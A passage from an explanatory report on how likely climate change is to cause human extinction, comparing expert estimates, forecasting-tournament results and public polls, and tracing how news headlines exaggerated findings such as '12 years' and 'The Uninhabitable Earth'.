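Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the guide, gave a more useful justification in an online discussion. He put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. He thought that probably much less than 10% of the chance of nuclear war, perhaps 1%, should be attributed to climate change. One per cent of the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000. Hilton admitted that this "seems a bit small" next to his overall estimate, but considered the two consistent.

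These estimates are consistent only if climate change adds most of the risk through other dangers, such as pandemics. Hilton also guessed that a war between great powers carries an existential risk of around 1 in 10,000, and if climate change accounts for 1% of that, it adds only 1 in 1,000,000. To get 1 in 10,000 from nuclear war alone, climate change would have to account for nearly 10% of the nuclear risk, a share he thought was probably much too high. Unless other dangers contribute most of the rest, his reasoning supports something closer to Halstead's 1 in 100,000.

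The answer also depends on how dangerous the world is for other reasons. If Ord's total of one in six were right and climate change were responsible for 1% of it, the indirect risk would be about 1 in 600, which is higher than his figure for climate change itself. But most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and it is unclear why a hotter climate would make either much more dangerous. It might do so by making governments less willing to cooperate. Two people who agree completely about the climate could still give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 because they disagree about AI or nuclear weapons.

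Estimates of indirect risk also overlap. If a drought led to a nuclear war that ended civilization, we could count the catastrophe under climate change or under nuclear war, but adding the two published risks would count it twice. 80,000 Hours points out that other threats can have indirect effects too, since a pandemic could raise tensions between countries and lead to war. To rank climate change above more direct threats, we would have to think that it worsens other dangers far more than those threats do.

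### Researchers who give no figure

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins quote probabilities for several causes of extinction in their 2025 review, but offer none of their own for climate change. They describe three obstacles to a reliable estimate. Some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, others have never happened, and some involve several dangers that interact in complicated ways. Human extinction through climate change has never happened and would almost certainly involve several interacting dangers.

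Kemp and colleagues don't give a probability of extinction, and their 5% calculation was only an illustration. They consider the worst outcomes "dangerously underexplored". The IPCC doesn't give a probability either.

Experts can reasonably refuse to give a number when there is so little evidence. But governments and charities still have to decide how much to spend on climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and any decision implies some view of how these risks compare. An explicit guess at least lets other people see which assumption they disagree with.

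### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The largest recent attempt to compare global dangers is the report of the *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which dozens of experts spent three years preparing. Christopher Murray, a health economist at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, co-chaired the commission and launched the report in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

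The Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, and the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 500 million DALYs. To be listed, a threat had to involve at least a billion DALYs by 2100. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem as calling the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", which is why the list includes both obesity and nuclear war.

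Of the 17 threats, the Commission rated only two as having "extinction potential" this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to design biological weapons. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, names the other 15, which fall roughly into these groups:

- **Environment and infection:** climate change, air pollution, naturally occurring pandemics, antimicrobial resistance
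- **Social and political conditions:** conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment, the collapse of international health aid
- **Personal health:** obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol use, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition, unhealthy ageing

The Commission left out other dangers that could in theory kill everyone. It considered asteroids and supervolcanoes too unlikely before 2100. "We excluded meteors", Murray says in *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commission also left out "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, because nobody has made any yet.

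Obesity has the largest avoidable burden, 23.1 billion DALYs (healthy years of life lost), which is the gap between the best and worst futures that the Commission modelled. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) gives a climate change gap of about 1.89 billion DALYs between high and low emissions, from extreme heat, air pollution, malnutrition, floods and storms. Spread over 75 years, that is about 25 million healthy years lost a year. If each death accounted for 25 of those years, there would be a million deaths a year, which is within the range of published mortality projections.

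This is not a ranking of extinction risks, because DALYs count the healthy years that people lose and give no extra weight to the end of humanity. If eight billion people each had 40 healthy years ahead of them, killing them all would amount to 320 billion DALYs, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would amount to 0.32 billion in expectation. Even if Ord's figure were entirely a risk of extinction, including it would raise the climate total by only about a sixth. The calculation leaves out the lives of everyone who would have been born later, which Ord and Bostrom consider most of what extinction would destroy.

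The Commission's deadline of 2100 also matters because climate change is the threat on its list most likely to do its worst damage later, as temperatures would keep rising after 2100 under current policies. According to Cribb, a science writer, the Commission regards climate breakdown as a real extinction risk in subsequent centuries. He reports no probability for it, and his article is weak evidence for such an important claim. He credits the Commission with a sentence that appears almost word for word in the abstract of the review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. He also gives a collective estimate of 10% for extinction from AI, far above the estimates that Anderson reports from the Commission.

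### The forecasting tournament

The Commission had no historical record from which to calculate the chance of extinction, so it relied on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade each other. The organizers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

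| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

These are median estimates. The figures for AI come from specialists in that field, and likewise for nuclear war.

The tournament also included questions about engineered diseases, natural diseases and natural events such as asteroid impacts, but none about the probability that climate change would cause extinction. Participants could include climate change in their answer about all causes, but nobody can work out how much of the 1% or 6% it accounts for. Subtracting the specific causes from the total doesn't work, because medians don't add up that way.

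So the tournament provides no direct evidence that climate change is less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The Commission may have had good reasons for leaving climate change out of its top category, such as the 2100 deadline. But Ord gives climate change and nuclear war the same probability, 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), which is slightly higher than the superforecasters' 0.07% for nuclear war. His figure includes unrecoverable collapse, which the tournament didn't count as extinction.

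An older survey also had no separate question about climate change. Among participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report. The survey asked separately about AI, wars, pandemics and nanotechnology.

### How much are these numbers worth?

Weather forecasters improve by checking thousands of forecasts against what happened, but nobody can check estimates of extinction risk this way. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 is right, humanity has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a climate catastrophe over the next century. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000,000, the chance is 99.9999%. Either way humanity would very probably survive, so we would learn almost nothing from surviving about which estimate was better.

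Superforecasters' record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The tournament's organizers could not wait until then to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages careful thought, but a group can predict its own opinions very well and still be wrong about the world. The superforecasters and the experts also still disagreed widely after months of discussion, which suggests that they lacked evidence that could settle the disagreement.

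The evidence about natural causes is better. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the annual risk of extinction from natural events is below 1 in 870,000, or less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century, according to a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. But our ancestors never experienced rapid warming in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, so their survival is weak evidence about the risk from climate change.

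The climate estimates also come from a small, closely connected group, so they are not independent. Ord and MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, Halstead wrote his report to support MacAskill's book, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for commenting on its guide. None of the group is a climate scientist. Ord and Halstead trained as philosophers, and Hilton had worked in government and done some research in economics and physics.

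Including more climate scientists would help in estimating the direct risk, but would help less with the indirect risk, which depends on war, trade and how governments behave in a crisis. Climate scientists who have spoken about extinction, such as Schlosser, mostly call it very unlikely. That description is compatible with every figure in the table of climate estimates.

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which Ord and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that a disaster is nearly impossible may itself contain a mistake, so the full risk is

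(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

A figure as low as 1 in 1,000,000 for the direct risk from climate change is credible only if we can be almost certain that the argument behind it contains no serious error. Suppose we are 99.9% sure of the argument, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The total risk is then about 1 in 90,000, more than ten times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Physicists faced the same difficulty before a particle collider opened in New York in 2000. Published estimates of the chance that it would destroy the Earth ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, although the physics is much simpler than the future of human society.

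## How likely does the public think extinction is?

About a quarter of American adults say that climate change is likely to cause human extinction, and just over half say it is unlikely. Responses depend heavily on the question's wording, and pollsters have published figures as high as 75%. In a survey of young people in ten countries, 56% said climate change makes them think that "humanity is doomed". Published expert estimates of the risk are around 1 in 1,000 or lower, so a sizeable minority of the public is far more pessimistic than the experts. Many other people err in the opposite direction, doubting that humans are warming the planet or believing that scientists disagree about it.

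### What Americans say

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked US adults how likely they think climate change is to cause various outcomes, including "the extinction of the human race". The question sets no deadline. The latest results, from June 2026, are in YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026).

| Survey | People | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very or not at all likely | Don't know | Climate is not changing |
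|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1,000 | 13% | 18% | 46% | 18% | 6% |
| May 2025 | 1,137 | 8% | 20% | 59% | 10% | 3% |
| June 2026 | 1,109 | 7% | 19% | 53% | 14% | 7% |

In December 2025, YouGov asked another 1,126 people, and a quarter said extinction was very or somewhat likely. More than twice as many expected the loss of cities to rising seas (56%), mass displacement (57%) or serious damage to the world economy (58%). People correctly rated these disasters as more likely than extinction.

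The share of respondents answering "very" or "somewhat" likely fell from 31% in 2022 to 26% in 2026. That could be chance, because the margin of error for a difference between two such surveys is about 5 points. The fall in "very likely" from 13% to 7% is harder to attribute to chance, since margins are narrower for small percentages. YouGov also shortened its list of outcomes after May 2025, which may have affected the answers.

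| Group, June 2026 | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 9% | 24% | 33% |
| Independents | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Republicans | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Aged 18–29 | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Aged 30–44 | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| Aged 45–64 | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1% | 19% | 20% |

A third of Democrats expect extinction, twice the share of Republicans but down from 41% in YouGov's 2022 survey. The parties differ much more about lesser harm, with 86% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting serious damage to the world economy. Each age group contains only about 220 to 320 people, so small gaps between age groups could be due to chance. The share who call extinction likely is 26% both among people with a college degree and among those without one.

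Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In YouGov's May 2025 survey, 33% thought it likely that the Earth would become uninhabitable for all life, but only 28% thought it likely that humans would die out. YouGov found a similar gap in 2022 and suggested that some people expect humanity to carry on somewhere else. A few people may expect this, since 5% of Americans in a poll by YouGov (2017) preferred letting nature take its course on Earth and concentrating on colonizing other planets. But it seems more likely that many people answer according to how alarming they find the subject, without checking that their answers are consistent.

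In June 2026, only 7% of Americans said it was already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change, so at least 19% call extinction likely but don't say it is too late. Some of them may be warning that humans will die out unless governments change course.

### How wording changes the answer

In May 2017, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked 1,266 Americans to estimate, using a slider from 0% to 100%, how likely global warming was to make humans extinct. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2017) reports that 39% chose 50% or higher and 26% chose less than 10%. The median answer was about 30%.

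Numerical answers can also be misleading, even though they are more precise than "somewhat likely". The answers cluster in the bands that contain 25, 50 and 75, and 14% of people chose something between 50% and 59%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, which may be true of some of the 39%. Only 6% gave a figure of 90% or more. The Independent's *Nearly 40% of Americans think climate change will cause human extinction* presented even odds as a firm prediction.

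Adding a deadline should lower the figures, because an event can't be more likely to happen within 15 years than to happen at all. In September 2019, the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked US voters about the next 10 to 15 years, and 29% said it was very or somewhat likely that by then the planet would be uninhabitable and humanity "wiped out" (The Washington Times, 2019). *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for September 25, 2019* reported that the figure was 51% among voters under 35 and 12% among senior citizens (Rasmussen, 2019).

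That 51% is far above the 29% of under-30s who told YouGov in 2026 that extinction was likely at some point. Concern may have fallen since 2019, and Rasmussen published his poll around the time of a global climate strike. But the difference is so large that many of the younger voters probably weren't thinking about the deadline. Rasmussen also combined two claims in one question, so a voter who expected much of the Earth to become uninhabitable couldn't agree with that part alone.

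Rasmussen's published results, 29% and 71%, include no "don't know" answers. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they would see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes and let them answer "not sure". 45% said yes, 31% said no and 24% were unsure. In June, without the "not sure" option, 46% said yes and 46% said no. Most of the unsure people seem to have said no, so the missing option may have done little to raise Rasmussen's 29%.

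Rasmussen Reports, a separate company, and the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, asked a much more leading question. They asked 2,000 likely voters how many years it would take humans to become "completely or nearly extinct" if emissions kept rising as they had in the past decade. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2021), 83% chose one of four periods, from "10 to 20 years" to "more than 100 years", and 16% said that climate change would not make humanity extinct.

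The most popular answer, with 46%, was "more than 100 years". Someone who thought humans would last another million years could choose that, and so could someone who wanted the least alarming option, so the poll doesn't show that 83% of voters expect extinction. The pollster, Rasmussen Reports, nevertheless announced the results under the headline *Liberal Media Viewers Think We're Doomed*, based on the 54% of MSNBC fans and 53% of CNN fans who chose 100 years or less.

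Many people also agree with milder statements. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2019), 63% of likely voters thought climate change was likely to be "catastrophic for humans, plants and animals". A person could reasonably call the loss of coral reefs or a heatwave that killed thousands catastrophic without expecting human extinction.

The 75% figure comes from SWNS, a news agency. Schmall (2019), in *Most people believe climate change will cause humanity's extinction*, reported that three-quarters of 2,000 Americans believed climate change would eventually cause humanity's extinction. If the question did ask about "eventually", it was easy to agree with because it set no time limit. An online bibliography's summary of the story has an unfilled template field where the polling firm's name should be. The figure circulates without its question or method, so it is no basis for saying that most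 Americans expect extinction, especially when several better-documented polls found far fewer who do.

### Outside the United States

There are fewer polls on extinction from other countries. In Britain, the polling company ComRes polled adults in spring 2019, shortly after the activist group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London for 11 days. The Week's *Climate change could end human race, say majority of Brits* reported that 54% agreed that climate change threatens our extinction as a species, while a quarter disagreed. People could agree with this statement without thinking extinction is likely, even if they put the risk at 1 in 1,000, as Ord does. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

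The widest comparison is from 2019, when YouGov surveyed 30,000 people in 28 countries and regions. In most of them, a majority or plurality thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction. People in Western and Middle Eastern countries were less likely to think so, so American opinion may be fairly optimistic by world standards. However, YouGov surveyed people online, and fewer than 60% of people in China, India, Indonesia, Egypt, Thailand and Vietnam used the internet. The respondents there were all internet users, who may differ a lot from everyone else.

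Two other international polls are less informative about extinction. Common Dreams' *8 in 10 People Worldwide Fear Catastrophic Climate Change* (2017) reported that 84% of 8,000 people in eight countries considered climate change a "global catastrophic risk". Few of them can have meant the death of a quarter of humanity, which is how Kemp and colleagues later defined a global catastrophe. The World Risk Poll covers 140 countries, according to Gallup. But its question, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Hidden Consensus on Climate Change* (2026), is about the threat to people in the respondent's own country over the next 20 years.

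### What "humanity is doomed" measures

The most famous figure about young people comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, in May and June 2021. The survey listed seven negative thoughts and asked whether climate change made respondents think each one. For "humanity is doomed", 55.7% answered "yes", 40.7% "no" and 3.7% "prefer not to say".

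Being doomed can mean dying out, but it can also mean having a miserable future. The question was also about what climate change makes people think, and a person may have a bleak thought without believing it on reflection. The answers to another of the seven statements suggest that many people did not mean extinction:

| Country | "Humanity is doomed" | "My family's security will be threatened" |
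|---|---|---|
| India | 74% | 65% |
| Philippines | 73% | 77% |
| Brazil | 67% | 65% |
| Portugal | 62% | 52% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 39% |
| Australia | 50% | 48% |
| France | 48% | 50% |
| United States | 46% | 35% |
| Finland | 43% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 42% | 55% |

At least 12% of respondents in the United Kingdom and at least 13% in Finland said humanity was doomed but did not say their own family's security would be threatened, even though imminent extinction would threaten every family. They may have been thinking of the distant future or of other people, or they may have used "doomed" to mean "in serious trouble". The American figure of 46% is also well above the 29% of under-30s who told YouGov in 2026 that extinction was likely, although the two surveys were five years apart and covered slightly different ages.

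The yes-or-no format probably raised the result. Someone who half agreed had to answer yes or no, since "prefer not to say" is not a middle position. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that such formats can exaggerate people's tendency to agree, but argue that respondents can't have been agreeing with everything, because they said yes more often to negative statements than to positive or neutral ones. That is good evidence that respondents read the statements, but a habit of saying yes could still have added several percentage points to agreement with each one.

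Most respondents belonged to an online panel run by the research company Kantar. Panel members sign up voluntarily and collect points for completing surveys. Kantar told them the survey's length in advance but not its subject, so people worried about climate change had no special reason to start it. But about a third of those who began did not finish, and people who found the subject dull may have been more likely to give up. The survey also missed young people without internet access and, in some places, those who didn't speak English. Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

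The 55.7% is a simple average across ten countries, so Finland counts as much as India. Hickman and colleagues think it probably understates distress worldwide, because young people in more populous countries such as India reported more distress. They may be right, but ten countries are too few to represent the world's young people.

In 2023 several of the same researchers ran a larger survey in the United States, with 15,793 people aged 16 to 25. Common Dreams reported that 62.9% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The figure for young Americans in 2021 was 46%, but some of the increase may come from a change in method. In *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the yes-or-no questions with graded scales and then merged the grades into two groups. On their seven-point scales, "somewhat agree"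 counted the same as "strongly agree", so a person with mild sympathy for the statement might have said no in 2021 but been counted as agreeing in 2023.

Some of the increase could still be real. The share of young Americans who were at least moderately worried about climate change rose from 75% to 85% between the two surveys, and the researchers measured worry on a graded scale both times. But they also switched to a different set of online panels, which they describe as non-representative. They took more care than many pollsters to remove careless answers. For example, they excluded people who failed an attention check or who reported all seven kinds of severe weather in their area within a year. These checks make the answers more trustworthy, but they don't make the sample representative of young Americans.

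### Why "somewhat likely" is not a probability

The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. YouGov attaches no numbers to its answers, so each respondent decides what the answers mean. One person may call a 60% chance of extinction "somewhat likely", while another may say the same of a 5% chance because they consider that high for the end of humanity. The table applies two invented sets of meanings to the June 2026 results.

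| Answer | Share of people | If they use words as in a weather forecast | If they use words as for a plane crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 7% | 90% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 19% | 60% | 5% |
| Not very likely | 26% | 20% | 1% |
| Not at all likely | 27% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Climate is not changing | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average, without "don't know"** | | **27%** | **3%** |

The same answers could therefore imply an average probability of 27% or 3%. Even 3% is thirty times Ord's estimate, but Ord considered only the next hundred years, while YouGov's respondents could have had any period in mind.

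More people roughly agree with the experts than the average suggests. In June 2026, 60% of Americans said that extinction was "not very" or "not at all" likely, or that the climate isn't changing. All the published expert estimates for climate change are compatible with "not at all likely". But on the 2017 slider, only 26% of people chose the lowest band, below 10%, which contains all of those estimates. That may be partly because few people think in tenths of a per cent, and a slider encourages them to choose something in the middle. So we can be confident that many people greatly overestimate the risk, but not that the typical American puts it at 30%.

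### Mistakes in the other direction

Many people underestimate how far scientists agree about global warming. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a Yale and George Mason University survey of 1,068 US adults in April 2026, found that only 54% knew most scientists think global warming is happening. Another 25% thought scientists disagreed a lot, and 19% said they didn't know enough to say. Of all the adults surveyed, 16% said warming isn't happening, and 27% thought natural changes were the main cause.

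In 2017, the same researchers asked what percentage of climate scientists think that human-caused warming is happening. The median answer among those who gave a figure was 73%, while studies of the literature had found about 97% agreement. Only 13% of all respondents chose a figure above 90%. Since 39% of the same sample put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, at least 26% did so without knowing how strongly scientists agree about the cause of warming. People can therefore be too alarmed about extinction while also doubting the basic science too much.

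The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that 12% of respondents saw no evidence that the Earth is warming and 48% said human activity is causing it. About 20% of Republicans at every education level blamed human activity. Among Democrats, the share rose from 63% of those with a high-school education or less to 90% of those with graduate degrees.

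Wording also affects measures of denial. In May 2025, YouGov let people say that human activity was "partly responsible" for climate change, and 48% did. Another 11% said either that humans were not responsible at all or that the climate wasn't changing. In June 2026, YouGov offered no "partly" option, and 27% gave one of those two answers. Opinion may have shifted, but some of the increase probably came from people who think both human activity and natural causes are responsible. That view is still wrong about recent warming, but less wrong than denying any human influence.

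Many people expect climate change to hurt others more than themselves. In the 2026 Yale and George Mason survey, 68% expected at least moderate harm to future generations, but only 45% expected it for themselves. In YouGov's June 2026 survey, 14% thought climate change would do them no harm over the next 50 years, and another 7% said the climate wasn't changing.

Americans can often reasonably expect climate change to harm them less than it harms others. Carleton and colleagues project that deaths from heat and cold will rise in poor countries but fall in rich ones. Later generations will also live in a hotter world. Expecting no harm at all is harder to defend, particularly for the 13% of under-30s who do, because many of them will still be alive in the 2070s. Even those who stay safe from heat and floods will probably pay more for food and insurance.

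## Does news coverage distort the risk?

The best-documented fault in climate coverage is that, for years, leading American newspapers gave readers the impression that scientists were still divided over whether people were causing the warming. Some news reports instead exaggerate the danger, and a few headlines have announced that the Earth is becoming uninhabitable when the research behind them did not find that. Researchers have done much less to measure exaggeration, and nobody seems to have tested whether alarming news makes people expect human extinction.

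### How a finding changes on its way to a headline

A finding about the future climate usually has conditions attached. It holds for a certain emissions scenario, in certain places, by a certain date and with a certain probability. A headline has room for about ten words, so editors often cut the conditions first. Four changes can turn a careful finding into a misleading one:

- The worst scenario becomes the forecast. A model run on RCP8.5 shows a city flooding every year by 2100, and reporters write that the city will flood every year.
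- "Could" becomes "will", and the date disappears. An ice sheet that might take 2,000 years to melt then seems about to vanish.
- "Uninhabitable" spreads from some places to the whole planet.
- A target becomes a deadline. Governments need to cut emissions by a certain year to have a good chance of meeting a temperature goal, and readers learn that after that year it will be too late.

News outlets can report the same document very differently. In September 2026 UNEP published a report on what to do now that warming is certain to pass 1.5 °C. ABC News ran an Associated Press (AP) story, *Global warming will exceed limit, UN says* (2026), whose headline also mentioned a "path to get back below danger zone". Fortune's version of the AP coverage, *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* (Borenstein, 2026), warned that "some places" could become uninhabitable. On the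 technology site Futurism, the headline of *United Nations Concedes That Efforts to Arrest Climate Change Have Failed* (Wilkins, 2026) also described a planet "Spiraling Into Environmental Catastrophe". The article later said the catastrophic future was "far from certain", but people who read only the headline would not have seen that.

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million Facebook posts containing links and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link first. A qualification deep in an article does little to correct a misleading headline, because many people don't open the article.

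### "We have 12 years"

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) projected that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. In the report's scenarios that kept warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

*The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Four days later, Tremblay (2018) used the phrase "12 Years To Limit A Climate Disaster" in *The UN Just Released A New Climate Report* and listed *The Guardian*'s article as a reference. Some people outside journalism also chose the earliest date. On the day the IPCC report came out, the Oxford Martin School announced in *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018) that the world could pass 1.5 °C "as soon as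 12 years from now". This was accurate, but it left out the rest of the IPCC's range, which extended another 22 years.

Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist, was the IPCC author responsible for this part of the report. He objected to the slogan the following spring in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), explaining that people used it in two ways, both misleading.

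One was that climate chaos would begin after 12 years. Allen's best estimate was that the planet had warmed by just over 1 °C and was warming by a little more than 0.2 °C per decade, so it would reach 1.5 °C around 2040. If it had already warmed by 1.2 °C and was warming by 0.25 °C per decade, which was within the range of uncertainty, the remaining 0.3 °C would take 12 years, until 2030. Either way, he wrote, the extra warming would not "feel like Armageddon" to most of the teenagers then on school strike over the climate. The IPCC had not identified 1.5 °C as a boundary beyond which everything collapses.

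The other reading was that people had 12 years to act. Allen pointed out that the scenarios gave only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, so halving emissions by 2030 would not guarantee success. Missing the date would not mean defeat either, because the cost of delay grows steadily, with no sudden jump in 2030. Each year without cuts would add about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that somebody might later have to remove from the air, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne.

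The slogan also led to a poor fact-check. In 2019 Beto O'Rourke, then running for US president, said there were "no more than 12 years to take incredibly bold action". The AP checked the claim and quoted James Skea, a co-chair of the IPCC report, who denied that the panel had given humanity 12 years to save the world and added that "there is no cliff edge", according to The Washington Times. The liberal news site ThinkProgress reasonably objected that O'Rourke hadn't mentioned saving the world. His remark was a loose but defensible summary of what the 1.5 °C goal required, and Michael Mann judged it accurate. Skea was correcting a more extreme version of the claim that many people had heard.

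The early date has turned out to be about right. Borenstein reports that the UN now expects warming to pass 1.5 °C within a few years. The planet has already warmed by about 1.4 °C, so it will then be only about a tenth of a degree warmer than today. People who expected the apocalypse to start in 2030 will see a world much like the present one, with somewhat worse heatwaves and floods, and Allen worried about what they would conclude from that.

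### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a long article by David Wallace-Wells about how bad climate change could become if people did nothing about their emissions. Within days, sixteen scientists had reviewed it for Climate Feedback, a site where researchers assess popular climate stories. They rated its credibility "low", and most tagged it as alarmist, imprecise and misleading. The current version of the review, Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017), scores the article −0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2.

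The title went further than the article, in which Wallace-Wells wrote that "parts of the Earth will likely become close to uninhabitable". Daniel Swain called the title hyperbolic, because no plausible climate scenario makes the whole planet uninhabitable. Richard Betts, of the UK's Met Office, called the idea that the Earth could become uninhabitable on anything like the article's timescale "pure hyperbole".

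The reviewers also found errors in the text, and most of them made the danger seem greater:

- **Satellites.** Wallace-Wells wrote that new data showed the globe warming since 1998 "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought". In fact, researchers had corrected one satellite record that used to show less warming than the others. Carl Mears, who works on that record, explained that the corrected trend was about 2.6 times the old one if measured from 1998, an unusually hot year, but only 1.6 times if measured from 1999.
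- **Methane.** The article warned that some of the carbon in Arctic permafrost would escape as methane, a gas with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. That figure compares equal weights of the two gases. But a carbon atom that escapes as carbon dioxide forms a molecule 2.75 times as heavy as methane, so the fair comparison per atom is 86 ÷ 2.75, or about 31. Charles Koven, who made this correction, added that most old permafrost carbon seems to escape as carbon dioxide anyway.
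- **Food.** Wallace-Wells took a rule that grain yields fall by 10% for each degree of warming and suggested that 5 °C might halve the harvest. David Battisti, whose research the article praised, said the rule came from controlled field sites and described local temperature with everything else held constant. Alexis Berg, then at Harvard, pointed out that farmers do not grow all crops at their ideal temperature, and he knew of no study that projected a 50% fall worldwide.

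Some reviewers were more favourable. David Archer, of the University of Chicago, found several inaccuracies in the article but thought its overall thrust was "not wrong, wildly misleading, or out of bounds". Benjamin Horton said published research supported the article's figures for sea level rise. Victor Venema welcomed the attention to unlikely outcomes because they make up much of the total risk. The magazine then published an annotated version with sources and some corrections.

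Five years later, Kemp and colleagues complained in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had left catastrophic outcomes to popular writers. Fortune (2022) cites the book that Wallace-Wells developed from his article as an example. Journalists can reasonably take up a subject that researchers have neglected, but readers of the 2017 article had no way to tell an outcome with a 50% chance from one with a 1% chance. Berg suggested telling readers openly that the article is about the worst cases and discussing how probable they are, if only in words.

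### "Earth on Track to Become Uninhabitable"

In February 2026 the journal *One Earth* published *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a commentary by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues. It revives the 2018 hypothesis that feedbacks and tipping points could keep warming the planet after people cut their emissions. Ripple and colleagues distinguish a hothouse "trajectory" from a hothouse "state". The trajectory is a path that humanity might enter fairly soon and be unable to leave, and the state is the much hotter world it might lead to in the far future. They ask whether the world is now at risk of entering the trajectory and answer, "Science doesn't have a precise answer".

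Three days after the commentary came out, Futurism published Wilkins's article about it, *Earth on Track to Become Uninhabitable, Scientists Say*. The table shows the claim at each step from the journal to the headline.

| Stage | What readers learned |
|---|---|
| Commentary in *One Earth* | Parts of the Earth system "may be closer to destabilizing than once believed"; crossing thresholds could commit the planet to a hothouse trajectory; the exact risk is uncertain |
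| University press release | The planet is in increased danger of following a hothouse path; crossing even some thresholds could commit it to one |
| Futurism article | Ice sheets, permafrost and the Amazon are "all much closer to collapse than previously thought"; in the worst case, long-term warming reaches about 5 °C |
| Futurism headline | The Earth is on track to become uninhabitable |

Oregon State University's press release, *Course correction needed quickly to avoid pathway to hothouse Earth scenario* (2026), is urgent in tone but keeps the commentary's conditions. The Futurism article made the first real change, replacing "may be closer" with "much closer". Its headline also presented a possible path as the expected one and called a world 5 °C warmer "uninhabitable". That word is not in the press release or the main text of the commentary, and Wilkins did not use it below his headline.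 At 5 °C of warming, the heat would be deadly in some regions, but much of the planet would stay cool enough for people.

*Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*, a short news story in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, covers the risk better than the Futurism headline because it includes the likelihood. Its reporter also explained the feedbacks and the 5 °C figure, but she asked an outside expert how likely the outcome was. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University, called the likelihood low and said that such a severe scenario was still worth the world's concern.

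The same thing had happened to the original hothouse paper in 2018. In the Euronews article *World heading toward an uninhabitable 'Hothouse' new study warns*, Gliadkovskaya (2018) wrote that in hothouse conditions the "Earth will become uninhabitable". This was an exaggeration, but that time the scientists bore some of the responsibility. Their paper did list the planet's habitability for humans among the things "ultimately at risk", and The Daily Beast, in *Study: 'Hothouse Earth' Trajectory Threatens Habitability of Planet*, traced the language to the study.

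### What content analyses have measured

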